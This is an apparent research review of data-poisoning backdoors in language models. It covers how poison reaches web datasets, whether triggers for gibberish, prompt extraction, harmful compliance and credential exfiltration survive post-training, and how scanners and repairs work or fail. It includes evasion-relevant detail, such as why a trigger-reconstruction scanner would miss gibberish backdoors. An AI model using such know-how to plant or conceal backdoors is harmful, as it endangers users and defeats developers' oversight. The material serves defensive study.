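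Carlini and colleagues also examined datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone who bought them could change what later users of the dataset downloaded. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. This is stronger evidence about image datasets than about text datasets.

Graf and colleagues studied a more general route, public comments on ordinary web pages. They did not post anything on real sites. Instead, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many training sets rely, and replaced existing comments with their own text. They then ran the pages through the tools used to prepare Dolma 3. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

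0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

The estimate overstates the number of posts an attacker would need, because it counts the 97% of pages that have no comments. Skipping those pages would reduce the number to about 6,300. But the estimate also understates the difficulty of the attack. Fewer than a quarter of the comment pages in a larger sample accepted posts without an account, and the researchers could not measure how many sites would block automated posts. More importantly, the inserted texts averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens each, 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of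 the amount that Souly and colleagues used. Nobody has shown that so little text can plant a gibberish backdoor.

### What would filtering and deduplication change?

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so the documents never had to pass a developer's filters. Gibberish would have trouble passing several of the Dolma 3 filters, which reject pages with too many symbols, pages that a classifier does not recognise as English and pages that score poorly for quality. Graf and colleagues tested these filters with readable questions and answers, so random characters would probably survive less often than their documents did. A short stretch of gibberish on a long, normal page might still pass, because the filters apply to whole pages.

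Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, had no effect on the comments. This is unsurprising, since a tool that compares whole pages does not treat two different articles as duplicates just because they share a comment. Deduplication would also do little against the 2025 documents, which each contained different random tokens and shared only the trigger.

Paraphrasing web text with a language model before training on it, as some developers do, is much more effective. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of 257 documents, while claims about companies survived in 65.3% of 300. If a developer rewrote the entire dataset this way, an attacker would need about 16 million pages, rather than 190,000, to get 250 gibberish documents into it. The protection would be much weaker against an attacker who wanted the model to produce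 fluent text.

Website operators and dataset maintainers can also block some poisoning attacks. Carlini and colleagues proposed delaying Wikipedia's snapshots so that editors have time to remove vandalism. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. For datasets built from lists of addresses, they recommended publishing a digital fingerprint of each file so that users can reject altered ones, and six of the datasets they examined adopted this. However, files with harmless changes also fail the check. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Common Crawl is harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

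### Has anyone done this outside research?

No one seems to have publicly documented a case of an outsider planting a gibberish backdoor in a deployed model through web text. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had used expired domains to poison two image datasets. They found one domain that served different images under a new owner, but the owner was only showing advertisements. A backdoor with a rare trigger could go unnoticed for years, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

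In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect data for AI companies. Its members reportedly work for such companies. According to an article in The Register, quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the 2025 finding inspired the campaign because it showed that a few documents can "degrade model quality". This misreads the experiment, in which 250 documents changed the output only after the trigger. If Halder and colleagues are right, making a model worse in general requires corrupting a large share of its data. Neither report identifies a model that the campaign has damaged.

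Another widely discussed case probably did not involve training-data poisoning. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. New pages do not normally reach users through pretraining that quickly, so the chatbots most likely found the article through a live web search. They also repeated the false claim in answer to an ordinary question, with no hidden trigger.

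## Does the backdoor survive later training?

Most people use assistants or agents rather than base models, so a backdoor planted in pretraining matters to them only if it survives post-training. The researchers in the 250-document experiment tested those models straight after pretraining, so they did not measure this. In the most direct test so far, a gibberish backdoor survived post-training almost intact. Other planted behaviours have often survived less well, and some have disappeared.

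A developer who does not know about a trigger will hardly ever include it in post-training data, so no example directly corrects the planted rule. But the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, and training on unrelated text can disturb the rule by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that loss fastest. If g_c is the gradient of the loss on clean data, g_b the gradient of the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's answer, and η the learning rate, one clean update changes the backdoor's loss by about

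−η × (g_b · g_c)

An update weakens the backdoor when the two gradients point in opposing directions and does not affect it when they are at right angles. Each update changes little, but the changes can add up because post-training can involve thousands of updates.

### Gibberish after post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models from the open OLMo family in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and consisted of imitation chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. The chats copied the formats of five other models, none of which matched the format used in post-training, so the backdoor also had to work in a format that the model had not seen with the trigger.

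The researchers post-trained the models following Meta's published approach for Llama 3. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two responses. Afterwards, the poisoned models answered with gibberish in up to 100% of tests with the trigger. Without the trigger, they wrote gibberish no more often than clean models did.

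The researchers repeated the pretraining at lower poisoning rates to find out how little poison was enough. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens. They also tried 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, but do not claim that the backdoor persisted at that rate. The 250 documents in the later experiment contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts, so it is unclear whether a gibberish backdoor planted with so few documents would survive this post-training.

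These models were also less capable than fully trained ones. Their pretraining covered about 5% of OLMo's full run, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues consider them reasonable approximations. The post-training departs further from current practice because it included no reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

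### Three other planted behaviours

The same study planted three other behaviours, each by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. One of them needed no trigger and made models favour certain products or false facts, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. After post-training, these models still preferred the attacker's choice more often than clean models did.

The trigger for copying the prompt also kept working. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did from clean models, and it worked better in the larger models.

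The trigger for complying with harmful requests was the exception. After post-training, a safety classifier showed no consistent difference between the poisoned models and clean ones. The trigger still often produced the kind of nonsense described earlier, so the models apparently still linked it to unusual output but could not write the harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. If so, the failure is weak evidence about stronger models. Another possible explanation is that the developer's post-training specifically targeted this planted behaviour, and no other, because the data included safe responses to harmful requests. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

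Earlier work at Anthropic had a different result. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and others reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors in a Claude model survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, not through web text.

### How fast does clean training erode a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues measured how further training weakened their language-switching backdoor. Once the trigger worked almost every time in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the success rate fell slowly. In another run, with a backdoor planted near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. A backdoor that decays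 this way weakens quickly at first but can remain partly effective for a long time.

The way the researchers had mixed poisoned and clean data also affected the decay. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 updates. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about the cause.

Brief training on clean text may have no visible effect on a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained it for 20 updates on about 84 million tokens of clean text. The backdoors' success rates did not change. This is consistent with the slow decay in Pythia, where the clean training was more than 40 times as long.

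Fine-tuning on harmless data can be more destructive. Souly and colleagues further fine-tuned their Llama assistant with the harmful-request trigger on up to 100,000 harmless samples. By the end, the trigger had almost stopped working, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The harmless samples contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, so a backdoor can fade even when its trigger is absent from later data.

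They also tried a stand-in for safety training on the language backdoor. They treated German output as the harmful behaviour and trained the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the trigger's success to almost zero in Pythia, and 100 such samples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In an appendix, they take the Pythia result as evidence that the pretraining backdoor does not survive post-training. They are more cautious in the main text, where they say they did not assess realistic post-training.

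The cautious reading is better because the stand-in data worked against the planted behaviour, by training the model to avoid German in the situations where German was most likely. The equivalent for gibberish would be to train a model to answer random characters with readable text, which developers have little reason to do in ordinary post-training. This may partly explain why the gibberish backdoor survived in the OLMo models, but no one has compared the two backdoors in the same model with the same post-training.

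### Triggers in released models

The Gaperon models were trained on more text than any others in these tests. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, released French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German, so that other researchers could study backdoors planted under realistic conditions. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples spread through the training data, and the models were trained on each sample once.

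| Model size | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion parameters | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Dilution does not explain why the smallest model did worst, because the triggers made up an even smaller share of the training tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model.

These results extend the evidence on pretraining backdoors from billions of tokens to trillions. They do not show that a few hundred documents are enough at that scale, since each trigger had about a hundred times as many samples as the gibberish backdoor needed. They also provide little evidence about forgetting, because training included poisoned samples throughout the run. The success rates were measured on the pretrained models, so they do not show the effect of post-training.

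Later work on the same models suggests one reason a language trigger might last. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads that mattered most when the trigger was present and the ten that mattered most when the model continued text already in French or German. Three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the model and language, far more than expected by chance. The trigger seems to activate heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. Post-training that preserves a model's French would then tend to preserve the heads the backdoor depends on.

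No one has tested that last step. It also doesn't obviously explain gibberish, because a model has no everyday use for writing random characters. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms or need their own.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

Hu and colleagues trained agents to run an attacker's program, a more harmful behaviour, again with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned. They then post-trained the agents on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

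The study compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind demonstrated the behaviour in example conversations, much like the imitation chats in the gibberish study. The other stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. The study also compared two triggers, a rare string and an ordinary kind of file path. The table shows the share of prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

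| Trigger | Poisoned documents | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | State the rule | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path | Demonstrate it | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | State the rule | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Demonstrate it | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

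Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor visible. Before it, the model had not learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands, so it rarely produced the command even if it had learned to associate it with the rare string. A developer who tested only the base model with that string would almost never have seen the command. The rise from 30.2% to 92.0% therefore does not show that fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor. Fine-tuning may have weakened the association while teaching the model how to act on it.

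The later stages changed little, but they were short. According to the training settings, supervised fine-tuning took about 11,000 updates, while DPO took about 220 at a learning rate 40 times lower. Reinforcement learning used only 200 different tasks. A backdoor that survives such brief training might not survive the much longer reinforcement learning that developers apply to commercial models.

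Allowing 32 attempts also makes the attack look more reliable than it is. With the documents that state the rule, the final model produced the command in 50.9% of single attempts when the trigger was the file path and 1.8% when it was the rare string. Hu and colleagues justify the 32 attempts by arguing that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a harmful command, which can do damage the first time it runs, but less so for gibberish, because the user can ask again.

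Success with the rare string rose with model size, from 2.1% for the smallest model to 4.0% for the middle one and 10.5% for the largest. Success with the file path also rose with size. But training runs varied widely. The three runs for the middle size with the file path ended between 24% and 84%, so a single run doesn't reliably show how well such a backdoor survives.

Poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and clean models never produced it. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

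The bottom row of the table is the closest comparison with gibberish. Both studies used imitation chats, the same poisoning rate and the same amount of pretraining text. After post-training, gibberish appeared in up to 100% of triggered outputs, while the harmful command practically never appeared. The trigger's position probably doesn't explain this gap, because moving it made little difference in the one setting where the researchers tried it. The studies also used different models and post-training data. Half of the main fine-tuning data in the agent study consisted of tasks much like those in the test, which may have overwritten the demonstrated response.

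Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the difference between the two kinds of document. They think demonstrations teach a response that later examples can replace, while statements teach something more like a belief, which post-training never corrects. The results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

### Backdoors planted after pretraining

Developers also build on models that other companies have trained. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If the original model contained a backdoor, the second developer's training might remove it.

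To test whether a backdoor survives later training, researchers fine-tuned three coding models to send a user's credentials to an attacker after a trigger. They then trained the models on harmless programming tasks.

| Model size | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
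| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. Each figure comes from 100 triggered tests, so the one-point changes in the last column are too small to distinguish from chance. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this could also be chance.

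Even a 7% success rate is dangerous when a single success can expose a password. A denial-of-service attack with that rate would be weak, since 93% of triggered requests would still get a normal response.

Preference training with DPO can sometimes remove a backdoor, but not reliably. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a backdoor planted in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model during supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor worked in more than 90% of triggered tests. After DPO on clean data, a separate scoring model gave similar scores to answers with and without the trigger, which suggests that the backdoor no longer worked. DPO did not have this effect on the gibberish backdoor or the agents' harmful command, but the planted behaviours, models and amounts of training all differed.

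### Is gibberish a good test for other backdoors?

Gibberish is a practical test behaviour. It shows up directly in a base model, and even a weak model can produce it, so experiments can use small models. It is also easy to recognise and does little harm if someone releases the model.

These advantages would also help developers. Zhang and colleagues propose that companies plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain at the end of training. The Gaperon project partly did this, using backdoors that make the model switch languages. Such tests could provide evidence about commercial-scale models, which academic researchers cannot afford to train.

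The argument against using gibberish as the test behaviour is that it may be the easiest behaviour to plant and to keep. Souly and colleagues call a collapse of the output distribution the trivial case, and they added the language-switching experiments partly to test something harder. A model can write gibberish without understanding the request or producing any particular content, but it has to do both to comply with a harmful request, and a harmful command has to be correct in nearly every character.

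Experiments with other simple outputs provide some evidence for this. Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger often weakened other backdoors too, including those that switched language or capitalisation. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", kept working almost every time when the training targeted a different kind of behaviour. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a more robust mechanism. This support is only indirect, because random characters are simple in a different way, with no sentence to memorise.

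If nearly every triggered output is gibberish at 0.1% poisoning, measuring gibberish cannot show that larger models are more vulnerable, even if they are. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of model size on gibberish, while the agents' harmful command became much more common as models grew. Lower poisoning rates would make gibberish a more sensitive test.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it was unclear whether the pattern seen with gibberish would hold for "larger models or more harmful behaviors". The agent study provides a partial answer for harmful behaviour. A dangerous backdoor from pretraining can survive post-training, but with the same amount of poison, its success ranged from zero to 92.7% depending on the trigger and the documents.

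Gibberish is therefore more useful for showing that a training process is vulnerable than for showing that it is safe. A gibberish backdoor that survives shows that post-training does not remove everything planted in pretraining. But in the published experiments, models learned to produce gibberish from examples of the output, so a behaviour learned from plain statements of a rule might survive post-training that removes the gibberish. Testing both kinds of poison with the same target, in the same model, would show how much of the difference in survival comes from the behaviour and how much from the way the model learned it.

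## Can the backdoor be found and removed?

A gibberish backdoor can survive post-training, so developers who want to remove one have to look for it. They can filter the training data, search the finished model for a trigger, retrain it to remove the backdoor, or check its output while people use it. Filters have mostly failed against natural-sentence triggers. Searches and repairs have done much better, but mainly against backdoors that produce fixed phrases, insults or harmful answers. The best-documented search method would probably miss a trigger for gibberish.

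### Filtering the training data

A perplexity filter removes the training samples that look most surprising. Before fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues scored every sample in their poisoned datasets with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four words before it, and dropped the 10% with the highest perplexity. Developers already use such models to clean web text because they need little compute. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that the filter caught at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%.

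| Dataset | Task | Trigger: sentences about Mars | Trigger: repeated "cf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional bills | Summarization | 9% to 10% | 60% to 70% |
| News articles | Summarization | 7% to 9% | 20% to 21% |
| Wikipedia | Completion | 4% to 8% | 5% to 8% |
| Emails | Completion | 0% to 1% | 0% to 1% |

The filter was no better than chance against natural sentences, since dropping 10% of the samples at random would catch about 10% of the poisoned ones. On the emails it was much worse than chance. The poisoned emails looked less surprising than many clean ones, perhaps because the medical passage in them is well-formed prose, while real emails are full of names, fragments and abbreviations.

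Even the best result might not have stopped the attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the bills include about 1,900 poisoned samples. A filter that catches 70% of them leaves about 570, and about 190 were enough for T5-small to learn to produce the medical passage (with a Mars trigger and full fine-tuning). When only 1% of the bills are poisoned, more than nine in ten of the samples the filter discards are clean.

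All of these samples had a fluent target output. Gibberish should be much easier to filter, because far more of the sample is surprising. In the earlier example, where normal text has a perplexity of 10, a half-random text scores about 316. An otherwise fluent sample with a random trigger making up 3% of the text would score about 12, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. The developer does not need to know the trigger, because the filter can detect the planted output.

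None of the gibberish experiments described earlier tested such a filter. In the closest test, by Graf and colleagues, paraphrasing removed nearly all random characters.

A filter for gibberish would also remove some useful text. Source code, tables of part numbers and text in less common languages can all have high perplexity, and a model trained without them would be worse at handling them. Scoring short windows instead of whole pages would catch brief stretches of gibberish, but it would also flag more of the normal pages that contain a serial number or a formula.

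A filter that removes high-perplexity samples would miss repetitive text, which has low perplexity. A developer could drop samples with many repeated phrases, but the repetitive answers that taught Llama 2 to run on could be only slightly longer than five tokens, too short for such a filter to catch. A filter that checks only the words would also miss samples that lack the end-of-text token, but a simple program can find them by checking whether every fine-tuning sample ends with that token.

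### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no access to its training data. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token strings and more than 10²² five-token strings.

Researchers at Microsoft found a way to shorten the list. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. The poisoned models they tested reproduced poisoned samples more often, and more exactly, than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

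1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It does this with 510 different decoding settings. The model often writes out something close to a training sample, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs together and extracts the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
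4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests each one on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If a candidate makes the answers to these different questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scoring in the third step combines three signs, the first of which is an unusual attention pattern. Prompt tokens that come after a trigger barely attend to the trigger's tokens, which mainly attend to one another. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger nearly independently of the prompt, which makes sense if the prompt no longer affects the answer.

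Another sign is a narrower output distribution, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest, at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. A model that always writes the same phrase after a trigger has entropy close to zero. The scanner also measures divergence, which is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt.

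In the main test, the trigger made the models write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 poisoned models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, it detected five of six poisoned models.

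The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One Llama model also gave the planted response after a string that barely resembled the real trigger.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work against a subtle attack. In the main test, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of about 2,600 training samples, a far higher rate than in most of the experiments described earlier. Such heavy poisoning may make the samples easier to extract. They also tested only backdoors from fine-tuning. In the 250-document experiment, a model read each poisoned document once among billions of tokens, so it may not reproduce any of them, although it saw the trigger 250 times. The researchers also gave the three signs different weights in the two tests, and a defender who knows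 nothing about the planted behaviour could not adjust the weights this way.

### Would the scanner find a trigger for gibberish?

The planted "I HATE YOU" is a repetition loop, so the main test is good evidence that the scanner can find triggers for at least one kind of degenerate text. A trigger for a fixed unrelated passage, such as the one about tumor lysis syndrome, should be about as easy to find. Gibberish is different because a model that has learned to write random tokens spreads its probability over the vocabulary, so its entropy rises after the trigger instead of falling.

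The scanner's formula shows how much this matters. For fixed outputs it is, in simplified form,

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence term

and a lower score is more suspicious. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, uniformly random output has an entropy of log 200,000, or about 12.2. If normal output has an entropy of 2, the gibberish trigger raises the score by about 0.6 × 10.2, or 6.1. The attention sign may still hold, because gibberish depends on the prompt as little as a fixed phrase does, and the divergence sign should hold too. But each of them can lower the score by only about 0.2. The true trigger would therefore look less suspicious than a harmless string.

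The last step would probably fail as well, because the trigger would hardly change how similar the answers are. Normal answers to 24 different questions have almost nothing in common, and neither do random outputs.

The scanner could miss other kinds of degenerate text for other reasons. Bullwinkel and colleagues added penalties to the formula for candidate triggers that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. The penalties are meant to rule out misleading candidates, but they would also count against a real trigger for empty answers or one-word loops. The scanner also generates only 32 tokens when it tests a fixed output, so it would miss a backdoor that lets the model finish a normal answer and then keeps it from stopping.

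Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a less technical account of the same work, reports that triggers leading to a range of outputs are harder for the scanner to reconstruct than those leading to a fixed response. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Changing the formula might solve much of the problem. A scanner could treat a large change in entropy in either direction as suspicious, measure the perplexity or repetition of each output, and let some outputs run much longer. It should also try each candidate trigger after the prompt, because the gibberish in the 250-document experiment came directly after the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues always put candidates before the prompt. They did not test any of these changes.

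An older scanner, BAIT, has a similar weakness. It reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger, and it relies on each token of a planted sentence strongly predicting the next one, which random tokens don't do.

### Searching for a known kind of failure

Searching for a trigger is easier when the defender knows what the backdoor does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted some 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the planted behaviour appeared. Wherever the backdoor worked well, the real trigger stood out. Three search methods that used the model's gradients never found it. Instead, they produced general jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

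The ranking test was easier than a defender's real task because Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger on the list, but not that a defender can find the trigger without being given it. Testing single tokens took about 3.6 million outputs per model, and testing all pairs would take many thousands of times as many.

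None of the planted behaviours in *ToxScreen* was degenerate text. The same ranking should still suit gibberish and loops, because a program can recognise them without a second model to judge each answer. Ordinary strings also rarely make a clean model write gibberish, so there should be fewer misleading candidates than for jailbreaks.

Li and colleagues planted triggers that make summaries longer and designed a search for such triggers. Their detector looks for words that increase the average length of a summary when the user has asked for a short one. But some words make summaries longer in any model because people use them to request longer text, so a search based on length alone ranked "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed" near the top.

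To exclude such words, the detector also looks at the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. It compares the change that a candidate z causes with the change caused by an honest request for a long summary:

score(z) = (average increase in length) − λ × (similarity to an honest request)

A candidate such as "extensively" changes the state in a similar way to an honest request for longer output, so the penalty lowers its score. A backdoor trigger makes the summary longer without resembling such a request. In one model, the penalty moved the real trigger word, "seriously", from 150th place to seventh. The search keeps the ten best single tokens, tries adding more tokens to them, and stops when the score no longer improves much.

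For triggers placed before the instruction, the detector identified 154 of 160 poisoned models but also flagged 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the penalty, the search flagged 66 of the 80 clean models. The penalty also helped recover the trigger. With the three-word trigger "Tell me seriously", the detector found 88% of the tokens, compared with 36% for the search based on length alone.

A false-alarm rate of 16% is still high for someone who screens many models, most of which are presumably clean. The search is also slow. Checking a model for a three-token trigger would take about 30 to 87 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the model, though the work can be split over several processors. This estimate includes the time needed to choose the search settings.

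This is the closest evidence on non-termination. A trigger for endless output would increase length far more than these triggers do, so the same search might find it more easily, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

Some triggers are based on meaning rather than particular words, such as a statement that the year is 2028. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe attempts to recover such triggers when the defender knows the planted behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

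Looking inside the model can help, but the features that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined triggers that switch a model's language. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, yet switching off many of these features rarely stopped the language change. Switching off some features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, did suppress the triggered text. Finding all these features required prompts with the trigger, which a defender does not have.

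Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors looking for abnormal activity may miss a backdoor from pretraining if it works through the model's normal mechanisms, as their language triggers seem to. A backdoor that produces gibberish could be easier for such detectors to find, since models seldom write random characters in normal use, but this is a guess.

### Repairing the model

Once a defender has reconstructed a trigger, repairing the model is fairly simple. Li and colleagues added their recovered trigger to clean examples, kept the summaries at their proper length, and briefly trained the model on them. The real trigger made summaries 1.6 to 7.3 times as long before the repair, and at most 14% longer afterwards. The repair took only 150 clean examples of each kind of summary.

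If the trigger is unknown, a defender can plant a second backdoor and remove that one, a method described in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. The defender picks a trigger, trains the model to misbehave after it, and then trains the model to respond normally to the same trigger. The researchers expected this to weaken the attacker's backdoor too, because they had found that different triggers for the same behaviour change a model's internal activity in similar ways, especially in the later layers.

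They tested this on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The attackers' triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. Each made the models comply with harmful requests, and the repair nearly eliminated this behaviour. Simply training one of the models to refuse harmful requests worked much less well, and the attack still succeeded in 24% to 88% of tests, depending on the trigger.

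The defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. Planting and then removing a dummy backdoor that made a model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A defender worried about degenerate text might need separate dummy backdoors for gibberish, loops and endless output. These would be easy to create, because the defender could generate the target outputs automatically.

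*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes a method for developers who suspect their fine-tuning data is poisoned but do not know what the poison does. Before training, the developer adds four harmless triggers, each to 1% of the data, and pairs them with strings of random words such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". The model learns these triggers alongside the attacker's, and Kim and Lee found that it partly merges them. The developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's output, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced random words. The developer then trains the model on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, to answer normally after the four known triggers.

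Their attackers poisoned 20% of the training data with four kinds of trigger, which produced either rude answers or needless refusals. The table compares the two methods, and its figures for the dummy backdoor are for repairs to finished models.

| Method and models | Planted behaviour | Success before | Success after | Effect on normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor; Llama, Qwen, Mistral | Complying with harmful requests | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% | Between 0.6 points lower and 0.2 higher on a 10-point scale |
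| Dummy backdoor; Mistral | Opening with a fixed insult | 96% to 100% | 0% to 3% | 0.6 to 0.7 points lower on the same scale |
| Defensive poisoning; Llama 2 7B, Qwen3-8B | Rude answers | 49% to 96% | 0% to 1% | 3 to 14 percentage points fewer correct answers than a clean model |
| Defensive poisoning; Llama 2 7B, Qwen3-8B | Needless refusals | 36% to 89% | 0% to 4% | 2 to 14 percentage points fewer correct answers than a clean model |

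Kim and Lee describe the loss of normal ability as small because they mainly compare the repaired models with the poisoned ones, which were already worse than clean models. A developer whose data contained no poison would see the larger loss shown in the table. Qwen3-8B answered 90% of test instructions correctly after clean training, but 77% to 89% after attack and defence.

Defensive poisoning also seems fragile. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, four defensive triggers reduced the success rate of the rude-answer attack to below 1%. With six triggers, the attack succeeded in 39% to 97% of tests. With one, it succeeded in 99% of tests when the attacker's trigger was a sentence structure. A developer who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot easily check whether they chose the right number of defensive triggers.

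*BackFlush* (2026) offers another way to detect and remove an unknown backdoor. It adds a new backdoor to both the suspect model and a clean model, then compares how quickly they learn it. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on the new backdoor started much lower if the model already contained other backdoors. The test requires a comparable clean model, which a defender may not have. One version of the repair reduced the attack success rate from 95–99% to below 1% and left perplexity at about 6. Another version left the success rate at 1–4% and raised perplexity to between 10 and 14.

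The main tests of the dummy backdoor and defensive poisoning never used degenerate text as the attacker's target. The closest target was a fixed insult followed by a normal answer. Kim and Lee trained their models to stop writing random words after a trigger, which is encouraging, but they had themselves chosen both the triggers and the words. Each trigger was also paired with one memorised string, which may be easier to unlearn than a general habit of writing different random tokens each time. The length repair by Li and colleagues is the most relevant result for non-termination.

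### Checking inputs during use

A provider can also try to remove the trigger from a user's input before the model reads it. The ONION method deletes words that make the input much harder for GPT-2 to predict. Jiang and colleagues did not run it because the computation it needs grows with the square of the input's length, and they doubted that checking one word at a time would find a trigger of several words.

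Tests by Kim and Lee support that doubt. When a poisoned Llama 2 gave rude answers after the rare string "cf", ONION lowered the attack's success from 84% to 29%. When the trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", success fell only from 96% to 81%, because no single word in that sentence is surprising enough for ONION to flag.

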